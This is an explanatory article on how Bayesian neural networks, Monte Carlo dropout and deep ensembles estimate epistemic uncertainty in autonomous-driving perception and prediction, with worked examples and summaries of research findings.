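# Bayesian neural networks and epistemic uncertainty in autonomous driving

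## What is epistemic uncertainty in a driving system?

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from a model's limited knowledge and that more suitable data could reduce. In autonomous driving, the models are mostly neural networks. A network trained on daytime pictures of Californian streets has little basis for classifying a snow-covered tram stop, but it will still output a classification, often with high confidence. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of one fixed value for each. Sampling several sets of weights and comparing their outputs gives an estimate of the network's epistemic uncertainty. A vehicle might use this estimate to slow down or call for remote help when it encounters situations unlike those in its networks' training data.

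### The parts of a driving system

A traditional driving system is a pipeline of modules. Perception turns camera images, radar and lidar (laser range measurements) into a description of the scene, such as which pixels are road, where a cyclist is, and where the vehicle is on the map. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering and braking. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that errors accumulate across the interfaces between these modules. An end-to-end network avoids the interfaces by mapping sensor input directly to driving actions, while a modular end-to-end network keeps recognisable stages but trains them jointly. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a newer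 family of systems that adds a language model, partly because plain end-to-end networks remained hard to interpret and prone to failure in rare scenes.

Current commercial systems mix these designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and scene labels, and a slower vision-language model for scenes that need more reasoning. Slides in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) show a decoder after both, whose outputs include driving actions and forecasts of other road users. So even a large jointly trained model can have intermediate outputs, each of which can have its own uncertainty.

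### Noise and ignorance

Not all uncertainty is epistemic. Take a figure 150 metres away on a wet night, a smear a few pixels wide. It may be a pedestrian or a signpost. Another million pictures of equally blurred figures would teach a network the right odds, but they would not settle this case. That is aleatoric uncertainty: it comes from noise or ambiguity in the input or outcome, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it. (A better camera might, or two seconds of driving closer.)

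Suppose a cargo rickshaw is ten metres ahead in full sunshine, so the image is clear, but the network's training data contained no rickshaws. The network's uncertainty about the object is epistemic, and training on some labelled pictures of rickshaws would probably remove most of it.

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, estimated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for each pixel. Aleatoric uncertainty was high at object boundaries and for distant objects. Epistemic uncertainty was high for things that were rare in the training set, such as people in one depth-estimation example. When they trained on a quarter, half and all of Make3D, a set of images with laser-measured depths, the epistemic variance on test images fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5.

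The paper's test on unfamiliar images gave less clear results. A network trained on the road scenes of the CamVid dataset and tested on indoor rooms showed almost nine times the epistemic variance it had on roads. But its aleatoric entropy also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar inputs. The same experiment shows why the definition needs the word "suitable". Training on all of CamVid instead of a quarter of it did not lower the epistemic variance on the indoor images (0.0118 with the full dataset, 0.0109 with a quarter), because more road scenes do not teach a network about rooms. Rooms are also an extreme case, and a street in a different city would differ much less from the training data.

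### Why a high softmax score does not show familiarity

A classification network computes a raw score $f_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into numbers that sum to one with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Softmax outputs look like probabilities, and they can serve as probabilities on inputs similar to the training data. But softmax only compares the listed classes with one another. If the only classes are "car" and "pedestrian" and "car" scores five points higher, "car" gets 0.993, whether the input is a car or a rickshaw. The output would be the same even if both raw scores were unusually low for a car, as long as the five-point gap remained. The lecture notes *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* make the related point that a softmax output is a point estimate, because it comes from one set of weights, and another set that fits the training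 data equally well might have produced a quite different output.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this problem occurs in a large class of networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is affine (a linear map plus a constant) within each. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each class score then changes linearly at its own rate, so the gap between the top score and the rest grows without limit and the softmax value of the top class tends to 1. This holds for almost every starting input under a very mild condition on the weights.

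The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel brightness has a maximum. The experiments in the same paper are more relevant to cameras. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, had an average top confidence of 0.949 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten. This drop was too small to be useful, since a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a partial fix by adding an extra class whose score provably comes to dominate the others far from the data.

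### Averaging over many networks

The Bayesian remedy is to stop relying on one set of weights. Write $w$ for the weights and $D$ for the training data. One starts with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights chosen before any data come in, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The result is the posterior, the distribution over weights after the training data have been taken into account. Settings of the weights that explain the data well get more of the probability. To predict an output $y$ for a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. In practice one draws $M$ networks and takes the plain mean:

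$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

This average is the predictive distribution. The term $p(D)$ is hard to compute because it requires a sum over every possible setting of the weights. That sum is infeasible for a network with millions of weights, so all practical methods sample from an approximation to the posterior.

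A small experiment by Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, shows how averaging over many networks helps. They generated 1,000 noisy points along a sine curve, all with $x$ between −3 and 3. A single network that output a mean and a variance matched the curve and its noise well inside that interval, but outside it the predictions were wrong and the predicted variance stayed small. They then averaged over 1,000 networks, drawn with a slow but accurate sampling method. The spread of this averaged prediction widened where there were no data, because plausible networks must all follow the points inside the interval but can differ outside it.

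Sampled networks can disagree away from the data, but they don't always. Their behavior there also depends on the network's architecture and the choice of prior, and they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Splitting the total into two parts

Once there are several networks, their disagreement can be separated from the doubt that each one expresses individually. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, give two ways to do it. The first uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin:

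$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y \mid x, D)\big]}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[p(y \mid x, w)]\big]}_{\text{expected entropy (aleatoric)}} + \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{mutual information (epistemic)}}$$

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Subtracting the expected entropy, which is the average of the individual networks' entropies, gives the mutual information. This is the part of the total that comes from disagreement between the sampled networks.

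Suppose three networks look at a shape by the kerb and output a probability that it is a pedestrian rather than some other object.

| Outputs of the three networks | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.52 bits | 0.48 bits |

In the second row, the outputs 0.95 and 0.05 each have an entropy of 0.286 bits and the middle output has 1 bit, so the mean is about 0.52 and the remaining 0.48 is disagreement. A planner that received only the averaged 0.5 could not distinguish the two rows. Ideally, the blurred figure at night would produce the first row and the rickshaw the second.

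Depeweg and colleagues also show why disagreement should count as the reducible part of the uncertainty. The mutual information equals the expected drop in the entropy of the weights from learning the correct label for this input. It therefore need not be highest where data are scarcest. In a toy simulation with 7,500 recorded movements, epistemic uncertainty was highest in one corner of the space, where the motion was harder to learn, although the data were scarcest in another. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes the entropy split as the most widely used, but researchers dispute whether mutual information isolates ignorance as fully as the formula implies.

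The second decomposition suits quantities such as positions and distances. If network $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, then

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{mean of variances (aleatoric)}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_m[\mu_m]}_{\text{variance of means (epistemic)}}$$

Suppose three networks forecast how far a pedestrian will have stepped into the road two seconds from now, with means of 0, 1 and 2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres each. The total variance is the mean of the variances, 0.25, plus the variance of the means, 0.67, so nearly three quarters of it comes from disagreement between the networks. Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, use this formula with three networks to forecast pedestrians' paths for a mobile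 robot. Their planner receives the total and keeps a larger distance when it is higher. That is reasonable for avoiding a collision, where the source of the uncertainty hardly matters. The source matters more for deciding what data to collect next, or whether to trust the network's output at all.

### Distribution shift on city streets

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Researchers call an individual input that is unlike the training data out-of-distribution (OOD). In driving, such inputs can come from snow that covers lane markings, fog that reduces contrast, roadworks that change the layout overnight, or a new city with different signs, kerbs and taxis. They can also come from objects for which the network has no class, such as a fallen wardrobe, or from unfamiliar behaviour, such as the region-specific driving habits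 that Xu and colleagues mention. Xu and colleagues also describe a shift that the vehicle itself causes. A network that imitates expert drivers is trained mostly on the situations experts get into, so a small steering error can put the vehicle in a position unlike any in the training data, where the next error is likely to be larger.

Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that over 4,400 cars were recalled and that three more vehicles entered lanes closed off by cones days after a software update meant to reduce the problem. Neither article traces the failures to unfamiliar data, and the fault may lie in the map or the planner,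 but both show that temporary changes such as a row of cones can alter where a car may drive on an ordinary road.

Distribution shift and epistemic uncertainty do not always rise together. Fog adds noise to the image even for a network trained on plenty of fog. Shift that leaves epistemic uncertainty low is more dangerous. If drivers in a new city routinely turn across oncoming traffic as the light changes, the scene may look familiar while the outcome differs from anything in the training data. Sampled networks would then make the same wrong forecast, and the mutual information would be close to zero.

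### Passing uncertainty from module to module

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) mainly argues that an uncertainty estimate does nothing for safety if the next module never receives it. The paper starts from a fatal crash in May 2016, in which the perception system of a car with assisted driving mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and the error carried through to motion planning. It argues that reducing each module's errors in isolation is not enough, and that every module should take a probability distribution as input and pass one on, so that only the final control output is a hard decision.

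Their example is an intersection where an oncoming car is about to turn across the vehicle's path. Perception detects the car but misses its flashing indicator. In an illustration with invented numbers, perception gives a probability of 0.3 that the indicator is on, and prediction gives a probability of a turn of 0.9 if it is on and 0.05 if it is off. If perception rounds its output to "off", the planner uses a 5% chance of a turn. If perception passes on the 0.3, the chance is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 30%, and braking becomes the sensible choice.

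That arithmetic would work with any reliable probability, Bayesian or not. The case for Bayesian networks depends on whether they produce a figure like 0.3 when a single softmax network, facing an unfamiliar indicator design, might output 0.01, which would not help if passed on. It also depends on calibration, meaning how closely a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. McAllister and colleagues present the intersection as a hypothetical, and neither they nor Kendall and Gal, who write that real-time Bayesian tools could have averted the 2016 crash, report running such a network on that scene.

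Passing epistemic uncertainty from perception to later modules is difficult. Perception could pass on a set of samples, but producing them is slow. Kendall and Gal's network needed 150 milliseconds per image on a 2017 graphics card, and drawing 50 samples often made it 50 times slower. At that rate, each image takes 7.5 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second covers more than 200 metres. Representing the uncertainty compactly enough for the next module was an open problem, and approximations at each stage can compound. *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020) considers the task much harder in a modular pipeline than in an end-to-end network, where one can compare complete driving plans instead. *Mimir* (2025) cites earlier work that detected distribution shift by comparing plans from an ensemble.

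Eight years later, *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that uncertainty estimates were still used mainly as a diagnostic and rarely in planning or control. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) objects to acting on the size of an uncertainty and argues that planning should depend on whether resolving it would change the plan. An unidentifiable object behind a fence and one in the vehicle's lane can have the same mutual information, but only the one in the lane is a reason to brake.

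## How do Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout estimate it?

Averaging over many networks requires samples from the posterior, and Bayes' rule defines the posterior without offering a practical way to draw them. With its denominator written out, the rule is

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\, p(w')\, dw'}$$

The numerator is easy to compute for one setting of the weights. One runs the network on the training data, multiplies together the probabilities it gives to the correct outputs, and multiplies the result by the prior. The integral in the denominator, known as the evidence, is much harder to compute. With only ten candidate values for each of 100 weights, a sum over every setting would have $10^{100}$ terms. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) also explain in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that the form of a neural network does not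 lend itself to exact integration.

The posterior can be computed exactly for a model with a single weight, which makes such a model useful for checking the approximations. Suppose the model estimates a fixed quantity $w$ from $N$ readings, each with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the prior on $w$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior is then a Gaussian with variance $1/(N+1)$, which is 0.09 after ten readings and 0.001 after a thousand. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink in roughly this way as data accumulate.

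### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods produce a long sequence of weight settings, each a random modification of the last. The sequence is designed to eventually visit each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the most relevant of these methods need only a function proportional to the posterior. The evidence, which normalizes the posterior, is the same for every setting, so it cancels when the method compares two of them.

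Researchers use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) as the reference method in this family. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape in which low ground means high posterior probability. In each round, HMC gives the particle a random push and uses the landscape's gradient to follow its path in many small steps. It then accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for the error from the finite step size. The gradient lets the particle travel far in one round, whereas a random walk would stay close to its starting point. Given unlimited time, the samples come from the true posterior.

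The problem with HMC is how long it takes. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it for a 20-layer network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each sample took 70,248 steps, each requiring a gradient over all 40,960 training images. The full run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training set in ordinary training. Ordinary training needs less computation partly because each step uses a small random batch of images, but using such batches in a sampler adds noise that biases the samples.

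Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to study how a nearly exact posterior behaves, not as a practical method, and the results were mixed. On ordinary test images, the HMC average was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. It was also slightly better at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. An unfamiliar image received lower confidence than a familiar one in 88% of random pairs, compared with 85% for the ensemble and 99% for a specialised detector. But on images with artificial corruptions such as noise, HMC was the least robust method they tried, and at high intensities a single conventional network was more accurate.

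That last result matters for driving, where corrupted images are common. A method can approximate the posterior closely and still perform badly under distribution shift, because the posterior depends on the prior and the architecture as well as the data. HMC was also only approximate here. About 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard convergence check, but some individual weights clearly had not converged.

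### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the true posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, which turns the integral into an optimisation problem. The usual family gives each weight its own independent Gaussian:

$$q_\theta(w) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}(w_i;\, \mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

Training now adjusts a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q - \log p]$, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

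One cannot compute the divergence from $q_\theta$ to the posterior directly, because the posterior contains the unknown evidence. But the logarithm of the evidence splits into two parts:

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(w) \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big)$$

The left side does not depend on $\theta$, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. Every term in the ELBO can be estimated. The expected log-likelihood is high when networks drawn from $q_\theta$ fit the training data. The KL penalty keeps $q_\theta$ close to the prior, which stops the standard deviations from collapsing to zero.

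The expected log-likelihood is a sum over training examples, so its weight relative to the KL penalty grows with $N$. In the one-weight model, the part of the ELBO that depends on $\sigma$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(N+1)\sigma^2 + \log\sigma$, which is highest at $\sigma^2 = 1/(N+1)$. Variational inference is exact in this case because the true posterior is also Gaussian.

Training needs the gradient of an average over random weights, and random draws have no obvious gradient. The reparameterisation trick solves this by moving the randomness into a separate variable. Blundell and colleagues call the resulting algorithm Bayes by Backprop, and each training step goes as follows:

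1. Draw a noise value $\varepsilon_i$ from a standard Gaussian for every weight.
2. Set $w_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i$. If $\mu_i = 0.4$, $\sigma_i = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon_i = -1.5$, the weight is 0.25.
3. Run the network with these weights on a batch of data and compute the negative ELBO, counting only the batch's share of the KL penalty.
4. Compute the gradient with ordinary backpropagation and update $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$. A change in $\mu_i$ moves the weight by the same amount, and a change in $\sigma_i$ moves it by $\varepsilon_i$ times as much.

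For a prediction, one draws several networks from the trained $q_\theta$ and averages their outputs as before.

Valdenegro-Toro (2026) writes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that Bayes by Backprop does not scale to large models because the random draws make the loss unstable, and it can grow to infinity. A variant called Flipout steadies the training by randomly flipping the signs of the noise, so that every example in a batch effectively gets different weights. *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* recommends starting with very small standard deviations. Izmailov and colleagues initialized the means of their variational network from a conventionally trained one.

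### Correlations between weights

The weights of a trained network are far from independent. One weight can often rise if another falls, with little effect on how well the network fits the data. A factorised Gaussian leaves out these dependencies because it models the uncertainty in each weight separately.

If a linear model has two input features, "has wheels" and "has windows", and all 99 vehicles in its training data have both, then with the same noise and prior as before, the data determine the sum of the two weights quite precisely but leave their difference as uncertain as it was under the prior. The true posterior is therefore a long, narrow ridge. The KL divergence heavily penalises $q_\theta$ for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so the best factorised Gaussian shrinks until it fits within the ridge's narrow width.

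| Input | Variance under the exact posterior | Variance under the factorised Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels and windows (familiar) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Wheels, no windows (a rickshaw) | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The approximation slightly overestimates the uncertainty for the familiar vehicle. The variance it gives for the rickshaw is fifty times too small, and lower than the variance it gives for the familiar vehicle. Real networks are not linear, but the example shows why the error tends to be most harmful on unfamiliar inputs.

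Researchers have debated for decades how serious this flaw is. The slides *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference* quote David MacKay, who wrote in 1992 that the diagonal approximation "is no good" because of strong correlations between parameters. They also quote a reply by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp, who thought it unclear how much is lost, since variational training itself shapes the noise in the weights. Training can in principle reach a solution in which the correlations matter less, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

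A single Gaussian also covers only one region of weight space. Izmailov and colleagues found samples from one HMC chain in three apparently separate regions of a two-dimensional slice through their posterior. They expect Gaussian approximations to miss many good solutions. A deep ensemble's predictions were also closer to HMC's than those of their variational network.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step, it sets the outputs of a random selection of units to zero, so that the network cannot rely too much on any one of them. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but Monte Carlo (MC) dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network $T$ times with different random selections, and uses the spread of the outputs as an estimate of uncertainty. This requires no change to the network, so the method also works on existing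 networks trained with dropout.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave this procedure a Bayesian interpretation. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. If $M$ is the learned weight matrix of a layer, each pass uses

$$W = M \cdot \mathrm{diag}(z), \qquad z_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } r \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1 - r \end{cases}$$

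where $r$ is the dropout rate. This defines a distribution $q$ over weights in which each column of the matrix is either zero or equal to its learned value. Estimating the expected log-likelihood from one random selection per training example gives the usual dropout loss. The KL penalty becomes approximately a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which is the weight decay that most networks already use. So ordinary dropout training approximately maximises an ELBO, and each pass at test time is a sample from the approximate posterior.

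The KL penalty is the weak step in this argument, because the KL divergence between a distribution with only two possible values per column and a smooth Gaussian prior is not well defined. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) apply the same reasoning to switching off whole blocks of layers. They acknowledge this problem and describe standard training as a practical surrogate for the ELBO. Gal and Ghahramani also support their interpretation with experiments. On ten regression datasets, MC dropout had a higher predictive likelihood than an older variational method. When they gradually rotated an image of the digit 1, the network began classifying it as a 5, but the softmax outputs of 100 passes on those images were spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

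Their experiments also show how much the estimate depends on the design of the network. They trained two networks on the same measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Beyond the training period, the uncertainty kept growing in the network of ReLU units but stayed bounded in the network of tanh units, whose outputs level off. Neither network predicted the seasonal cycle.

### A worked example

Suppose a network estimates the distance to a car ahead, and five passes with dropout give 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 metres. The mean is 20 metres, and the epistemic variance is the average squared difference from it:

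$$\frac{(-2)^2 + (-1)^2 + 0^2 + 1^2 + 2^2}{5} = 2 \text{ m}^2$$

Suppose the network also has a noise head, an extra output trained to predict the variance of the measurement noise (the aleatoric variance) for each input, and that it predicts 1 m² on every pass. The total variance is then 2 + 1 = 3 m², and the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7 metres. A planner that allows for two standard deviations would treat the car as about 16.5 metres away. If it received only the aleatoric variance, it would use 18 metres.

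The figure of 2 m² is rough, because with five roughly Gaussian outputs the standard error of a variance is about 70% of its value. With fifty outputs, it is about 20%. (Dividing by four instead of five, which corrects a small bias, would give 2.5 m² and a total standard deviation of about 1.9 metres.) Gal and Ghahramani found that ten passes can give a reasonable estimate. They also note that the passes can run at the same time, so more passes need not add delay if the computer has spare capacity. Computers in cars often have little spare capacity, and *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2020) calls the repeated passes a major obstacle for safety-critical systems.

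### Does the spread shrink with more data?

In 2016 the reinforcement learning researcher Ian Osband objected that the spread of the MC dropout distribution depends on the dropout rate and does not necessarily shrink with more data. Such a distribution would not be a posterior in any useful sense.

Suppose dropout sets the weight in the one-weight model to zero on 20% of passes. Minimising the squared error makes the learned weight equal to the average of the readings (ignoring weight decay), so four fifths of the passes output that average and one fifth output zero. The standard deviation is 40% of the average, whether the model was trained on ten readings or ten million. In a wider model that adds up 100 such weights, the random zeros partly cancel and the standard deviation falls to about 5%, but it still does not depend on the number of readings. Doubling the dropout rate would increase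 the "epistemic" uncertainty without any change in what the model had learned.

Large networks are less rigid than this, because training can find weights that make the output less sensitive to the missing units. Kendall and Gal's depth experiment used MC dropout, and its epistemic variance fell as the training set grew. This is consistent with Osband's objection, which is only that nothing in the method ensures the variance falls by the right amount. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper on agents that learn by trial and error, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer judged many popular uncertainty methods poorly suited to making sequences of decisions.

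In reply, *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, argues that the dropout rate should not be fixed. It analyses linear regression and treats the rate as another parameter of $q$, chosen to maximise the ELBO. Dropout adds error to every training example, so the total added error grows with the amount of data, while the part of the KL penalty that favours dropout stays constant. As the data grow without limit, the best rate goes to zero and the approximate posterior shrinks to a point, as it should.

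However, optimising the dropout rate can take the spread from never shrinking to shrinking much too fast. With 20 readings that average 1, the chapter's formulas give the one-weight model a variance about 700 times smaller than the exact posterior's. For deep networks, the same chapter reports mixed results from optimising the rate. On one small dataset, with one setting of the assumed noise, the ELBO favoured a rate of 0.5 over no dropout, although 0.5 gave worse predictions on test data.

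Concrete dropout makes the rate learnable in practice. An on/off switch has no gradient with respect to its probability, so Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, replace it with a smooth one. For each unit they draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

$$\tilde{z} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

then multiply the unit's output by $1 - \tilde{z}$. At a low temperature $t$, such as 0.1, nearly every $\tilde{z}$ is close to 0 or 1. With $r = 0.2$, a draw of $u = 0.9$ gives 0.9997 and effectively switches the unit off, while $u = 0.5$ gives almost exactly 0 and leaves it on. Because $\tilde{z}$ changes smoothly with $r$, backpropagation can adjust the rate of each layer together with the weights. The training loss also needs the part of the KL penalty that depends on the rate, which ordinary dropout training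 can leave out because its rate is constant.

Gal and colleagues largely accept the objection. They call a fixed dropout rate a degeneracy, because the network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which worsens its fit to the data. When concrete dropout was tested on synthetic data with a known amount of noise, the dropout rates it learned fell from near 0.5 with 10 data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. On the CamVid road scenes, concrete dropout improved calibration, and its segmentation accuracy was about the same as with a hand-tuned rate. These results show that the spread can adapt to the data, but not that it has the right size on unfamiliar inputs, since the training data alone determine the rate.

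### Networks that are Bayesian only in their last layers

Many driving networks use dropout or weight distributions in only a few late layers, mainly to save time. If the early layers are deterministic, their output is the same on every pass and needs computing only once. Suppose the early layers take 40 milliseconds and the late ones take 2. Fifty sequential passes through the whole network would take 2.1 seconds, but running the early layers once and the late layers fifty times would take 140 milliseconds. Arnez and colleagues add that random early layers slow down training, and that dropout in deeper layers suits the high-level features found there. Late dropout also follows ordinary practice in image networks, which have usually had it just before the last layer, as in Gal and Ghahramani's digit experiment.

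Concrete dropout partly supports this choice. In a network trained on handwritten digits, Gal and colleagues found that the learned dropout rates of the first two layers fell to zero once there was enough data, while those of the later layers did not. The pattern is not universal, since in their segmentation network for road scenes the rate was high in the second layer as well as the last ones.

A network with randomness only in its last layers does not estimate its uncertainty about the features those layers receive. Its early layers learned to extract whatever helped separate the classes in the training data. If those classes were cars, cyclists and pedestrians, the early layers may convert a cargo rickshaw into almost the same features as a small van. Every sampled version of the last layers would then classify the rickshaw as a car, so the mutual information would be close to zero. More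 passes would not change that, because the early layers have already discarded the information that distinguishes the rickshaw from a van.

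## How do ensembles estimate it, and can a single network do as well?

One way to avoid sharing early layers is to train several complete networks. A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same architecture, each trained separately from different random initial weights. The more their predictions differ, the higher the estimated epistemic uncertainty.

### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as a simpler alternative to BNNs. It has three steps:

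1. Give each of $M$ copies of a network its own random starting weights. The default is $M = 5$.
2. Train every copy on the full training set, in its own random order, with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct answers.
3. For a new input, run all the copies and average their predicted probabilities.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, already meets the condition in step 2. Squared error, the usual loss for quantities such as distances, does not, because it ignores how uncertain the prediction is. Each network therefore outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the true value $y$ (up to a constant):

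$$\frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Suppose a distance estimate is wrong by 2 metres. The loss is 7.3 if the predicted variance is 0.25 m², and 1.2 if it is 4 m². A much larger variance would increase the first term and raise the loss again, so training pushes the variance towards the typical squared error. On a toy curve with 20 noisy points, training with this loss gave better uncertainty estimates than training with squared error and using only the spread of the outputs.

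An older method, bagging, trains each network on a random resample of the data. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. Random initial weights and random ordering of the data produced enough variety among the networks.

### Why separate starts lead to different networks

The training loss of a neural network has many low points, and the random initial weights largely determine which one training reaches. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. These networks disagreed on the labels of test images much more often than snapshots from a single training run did. Their weights were also almost completely uncorrelated, though that alone is weak evidence that the networks behave differently, since swapping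 two hidden units changes the weights without changing any prediction.

They then took one trained network and sampled variations of it in four ways, including dropout and an independent Gaussian for each weight. The samples' predictions stayed close to the original network's. Because a bad network disagrees with a good one simply by making mistakes, they divided each sample's disagreement with the original by the sample's error rate. A sample that is 90% accurate and differs from the original on 8% of images scores 0.8, while one that is 60% accurate with the same disagreement scores 0.2. Networks trained from separate starts gave the best combination of accuracy and disagreement, and their advantage grew with harder datasets and stronger networks.

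The Gaussians in that experiment came from the last steps of ordinary training, not from variational inference. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, tested a factorised variational Gaussian on a small regression problem, where 200 HMC chains closely approximated the true predictive distribution. Between clusters of data points, the variational network was extremely overconfident, while an ensemble of 50 networks showed about the right amount of uncertainty. Adding networks quickly brought the ensemble closer to the true distribution. Drawing more samples from the variational network made almost no difference, because all the samples came from one region of weight space.

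### Ensembles under distribution shift

Ensembles became the default method for shifted data largely because of *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which compared ensembles of ten networks with MC dropout, variational inference, and versions of both that were random only in the last layer. The comparison also included temperature scaling, which calibrates a trained network by dividing all its class scores by one number fitted on held-out data. The main tests applied 16 kinds of artificial corruption, at five intensities, to images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

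Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption increased. Under mild corruption the methods were about equally well calibrated, but under strong corruption the ensembles were clearly better. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images and much less well on heavily corrupted ones. Five networks gave most of the benefit, although using 50 still helped. The last-layer methods did worse than a single ordinary network on the corrupted images, which supports the concern about deterministic early layers.

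The ranking varied across datasets, none of which came from driving. On handwritten digits, variational inference was the best method under strong shift, but Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on ImageNet. On advertising data, dropout beat the ensemble on one measure once the shift was severe.

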